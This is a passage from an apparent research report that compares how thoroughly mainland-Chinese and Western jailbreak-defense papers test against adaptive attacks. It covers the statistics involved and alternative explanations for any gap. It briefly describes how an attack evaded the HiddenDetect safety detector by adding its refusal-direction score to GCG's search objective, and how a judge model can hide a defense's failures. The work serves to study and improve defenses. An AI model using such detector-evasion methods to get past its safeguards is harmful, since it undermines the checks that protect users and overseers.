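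### The Wilson interval and Fisher's exact test

A share calculated from a few papers could easily have come out differently with other papers. The Wilson interval gives a range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. If p is the observed share, n the number of papers and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are:

- [ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

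The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails with small samples. If 0 of 4 papers include adaptive-attack tests, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 49%.

Fisher's exact test asks how surprising the split between two groups would be if the group made no difference. Three of the six coded papers reach level 2. If those three were a random selection from the six, the probability that exactly two would be mainland-led is:

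- C(4,2) × C(2,1) / C(6,3) = 6 × 2 / 20 = 0.6

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k papers from n. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one. The observed split is the most likely outcome, so p is 1.

| Cut-off, all 20 papers | Mainland-led | 95% interval | Western-led | 95% interval | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or higher | 3 of 4 | 30% to 95% | 1 of 2 | 9% to 91% | 1.00 |
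| Level 2 or higher | 2 of 4 | 15% to 85% | 1 of 2 | 9% to 91% | 1.00 |
| Level 3 | 0 of 4 | 0% to 49% | 0 of 2 | 0% to 66% | 1.00 |

With four mainland papers and two Western ones, no result could have reached the usual p < 0.05 threshold. Even if all four mainland papers had included a defense-aware attack and neither Western paper had, p would have been 1/15, or about 0.07.

Both methods also assume a random sample, but this sample is not random. The intervals account for sampling error but not for biased selection or coding errors, so they understate the real uncertainty.

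### How many papers would be enough

Coding all 20 papers might not be enough to show whether the two groups differ. If 5 of 10 papers in one group and 7 of 10 in the other contained a defense-aware attack, the Wilson intervals would run from 24% to 76% and from 40% to 89%, and Fisher's p would be about 0.65. Ten papers per group are too few to distinguish a 20-point gap from no gap, so this result would not show that the groups test alike.

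If one group had 5 of 10, the other would need 10 of 10 or 0 of 10 to bring p below 0.05. Extreme outcomes that are still possible, such as 2 of 10 against 9 of 10, would give a p of about 0.005. The full sample is therefore large enough to detect only a very large difference.

For a realistic target, one can borrow the gap that Abad and colleagues found between backdoor papers at AI and security conferences, 55% against 67%. There is no reason to expect the same gap between Chinese and Western jailbreak papers, but it shows what a moderate difference would require. An approximate formula for the number of papers in each group is:

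- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). With p₁ = 0.55 and p₂ = 0.67, n is about 255 papers on each side. Fisher's test is more cautious than the method behind this formula and would need about 275 on each side.

Coding errors further increase the number of papers needed. If coders misclassified one in ten adaptive papers and one in ten non-adaptive papers, the observed shares would be 54% and 63.6%. The gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to 9.6, and the study would need about 410 papers in each group.

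There may not be that many defenses to code. Mia and colleagues' broad survey kept only 63. Even the backdoor survey's 181 conference papers are too few to establish that its gap between venues is a general pattern, since a standard large-sample test gives p ≈ 0.16.

A researcher could avoid the sampling problem by coding every jailbreak defense paper that meets a stated definition. Any gap would then be a fact about those papers, though it might be a coincidence and not recur in later ones. Large gaps also take fewer papers to detect. Detecting a difference of 30% against 70% would take between 20 and 30 papers from each group, depending on the test, which one careful team could manage.

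### Explanations other than region

Even a convincing gap between Chinese and Western papers would not show that region caused it, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect testing. Six papers are too few to separate these influences, but they offer some hints.

#### Type of venue

The coded papers cannot be used to test this explanation, because only JBShield is confirmed to have appeared at a reviewed venue. The best evidence is still the gap between venues in the backdoor survey.

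Even comparing the two groups' papers from the same conference might not show how their testing habits differ. A group with weak testing habits could look strong at a demanding conference because only its best-tested papers got in.

#### Kind of defense

The clearest pattern so far is the difference between defenses that read the model's internal state and defenses that ask language models to judge text. Three of the four papers on internal states (JBShield, MTK, RTV and TERM) are at level 2, while neither of the text-based papers (EDDF and GuardrailAgent) is. Fisher's p for this difference is 0.4, so it could easily be chance. Within each kind of defense, the regions look much alike. Two of the three mainland papers on internal states reach level 2, as does the one Western paper, and neither region has a text-based defense at that level.

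A plausible reason, already suggested for the mainland papers, is that a numerical score is easier to attack than a written judgment. HiddenDetect, another detector, measures how closely a model's internal state lines up with the direction associated with refusal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added this measure as a single extra term in the quantity that GCG minimizes, to find prompts that both worked and scored low. The resulting prompts got Llama-2-7B to comply in 81% of cases and Vicuna-7B in 90%, and the detector missed nearly all of them.

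A text-based filter may also be meant to protect commercial models, whose parameters can't be used to guide a search. GuardrailAgent, for instance, includes GPT-3.5-turbo among the models it protects. This obstacle makes a level 2 test harder but doesn't rule one out. SelfDefend also relies on a language model's judgment of text, yet the paper tailors its attacks to the defense.

Defenses also differ in how much computation they need, and an attacker who tests prompts against the whole system has to run the defense each time. In their table of defenses, Xu and colleagues separate those that need a single pass through the model from those that need several rounds. Gradient Cuff, an extreme case, makes up to 110 queries for each prompt it checks. An ordinary GCG run tries 256,000 candidates, so sending every one through the detector could take about 28 million queries.

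To test this explanation properly, a coder would need several defenses of each type from each region. The result would also depend on how the coder sorts defenses into types. Xu and colleagues use five types, based on the stage at which a defense acts. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) uses three, for defenses that work on the prompt, change the model or detect attacks with a language model. Detectors that read internal states don't clearly fit any of those three.

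#### Year

The coded papers do not show the rise in levels over time that would be expected if researchers had gradually learned to run adaptive tests. Both border papers from 2024 reach level 2, compared with one of two from 2025 and two of four from 2026. But the two from 2024 were well-known defenses from Hong Kong, while most of the later ones came from a search, so the comparison is weak evidence about change over time.

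Publication year is unlikely to affect the current comparison between regions, because all six papers coded so far in the main groups come from the same two years. The full groups are balanced, with four papers each from before 2025, but year could skew the comparison if these older papers were coded in only one group.

The backdoor survey could supply better evidence on trends. Of its 181 conference papers, 135 appeared between 2023 and 2025, and Abad and colleagues recorded each paper's year and whether it included an adaptive test. They don't publish yearly percentages, but anyone with their file could calculate them.

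#### Computing budget

Access to computing power may differ between countries and between companies and universities, and a shortage could keep a group from running long searches. The coded papers suggest that a shortage matters little for reaching level 2, which Derya and Sunar did as a team of two.

*STAIR* trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, through an initial round of fine-tuning and three further rounds on answers the models had generated themselves. A group with the resources to do that could probably also have run a tailored attack on the resulting models. If an appendix confirms that the group ran none, lack of computing power is an unlikely reason here too.

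Budget may affect the quality of level 2 tests more than their number. A paper gets the same level whether its attack stops early or runs for weeks, and a team with less money might stop earlier. The coded papers don't allow a comparison of budgets, because only one of the three level 2 papers in the main groups, the RTV paper, gives a budget for its tailored attacks. To compare the two regions, researchers would need papers that report either hours on a named type of processor or the total number of queries.

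Money probably matters more at level 3, where the only known candidate is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers paper. If it qualifies, 1 of 3 Western papers would reach level 3, compared with 0 of 4 Chinese papers, but the gap might be mostly due to what a large company can pay for, not where it is based. A fair comparison would need a Chinese company of similar size that has published its own jailbreak defense.

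#### Difficulty of attacking language models

Adaptive tests may be hard to do well on language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on image classifiers had clear goals and limits. But a jailbreak can be any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition, so a search has no exact quantity to maximize. Words also can't be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can, which makes gradients less useful. Like Nasr and colleagues, they note that people still find better attacks than algorithms do, so defenders cannot search automatically for the strongest adaptive attack.

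The choice of judge can also distort the attack success rate. Rando and colleagues describe a defense that uses a language model to block harmful answers and is then tested with the same model as the judge. The model would already have blocked every answer it classifies as harmful, so the defense would get a perfect score by definition. If an adaptive attack got a harmful answer past the filter, the judge would classify that answer as harmless too, and the test would record the attack as a failure. A paper could therefore reach level 2 and report an attack success rate of 0% even if the defense was ineffective.

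The coded papers only partly support the idea that difficulty keeps researchers from trying adaptive attacks. Teams at two mainland universities and one American university produced automated defense-aware attacks by changing what a published algorithm searched for. Some of those attacks were weak, as the later break of JBShield showed. Difficulty may therefore do more to explain why some papers test weakly than why others don't run adaptive tests at all.

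Rando and colleagues also mention the contrary view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than attacks on images, because a developer only has to prevent certain outputs in every context, whereas an image classifier must give the right label each time. If so, difficulty is a weaker excuse for omitting an adaptive test.

The problem is the same in Wuhan and in Massachusetts, so it could produce a regional gap only if groups in one region had better access to something that makes the tests easier, such as skilled human attackers. None of the coded university papers describes using outside attackers, so the regions can't be compared on this point.

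### Conference requirements

If only some conferences required adaptive tests, that could explain a difference between venues and, through them, between regions. We found no calls for papers or reviewer instructions requesting such tests, either from venues in China or from international conferences. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, since conferences change their instructions every year and may not publish what they send to reviewers.

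Researchers have made recommendations, but these are not binding. Abad and colleagues advise developers of backdoor defenses to test against simple attacks as well as adaptive ones, because a defense that handles hard cases may still fail on easy ones. In one of their experiments, an attack from 2017 succeeded 93.8% of the time against a published defense. A rule that required only adaptive tests could miss such a failure.

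Rando and colleagues instead propose that each paper state whether it studies a real-world weakness or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that readers evaluate it accordingly. For papers that try to advance understanding, they recommend narrow problems with formal limits, where researchers can measure progress. Reviewers who adopted this advice could ask for a thorough adaptive test within a stated threat model without expecting a university group to anticipate every possible jailbreak.

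Reviewers can also ask for adaptive tests without a written rule. Some conferences publish their reviews on OpenReview, so a researcher could count how often reviewers of jailbreak defense papers ask for adaptive tests and how often the final versions then include them. Comparing requests to mainland-led and Western-led papers would show whether reviewers treat the two groups alike. If a conference introduced a formal requirement, the best evidence of its effect would be the change in the share of defense papers with adaptive tests. That change should be compared with the change over the same years at a conference without the requirement.
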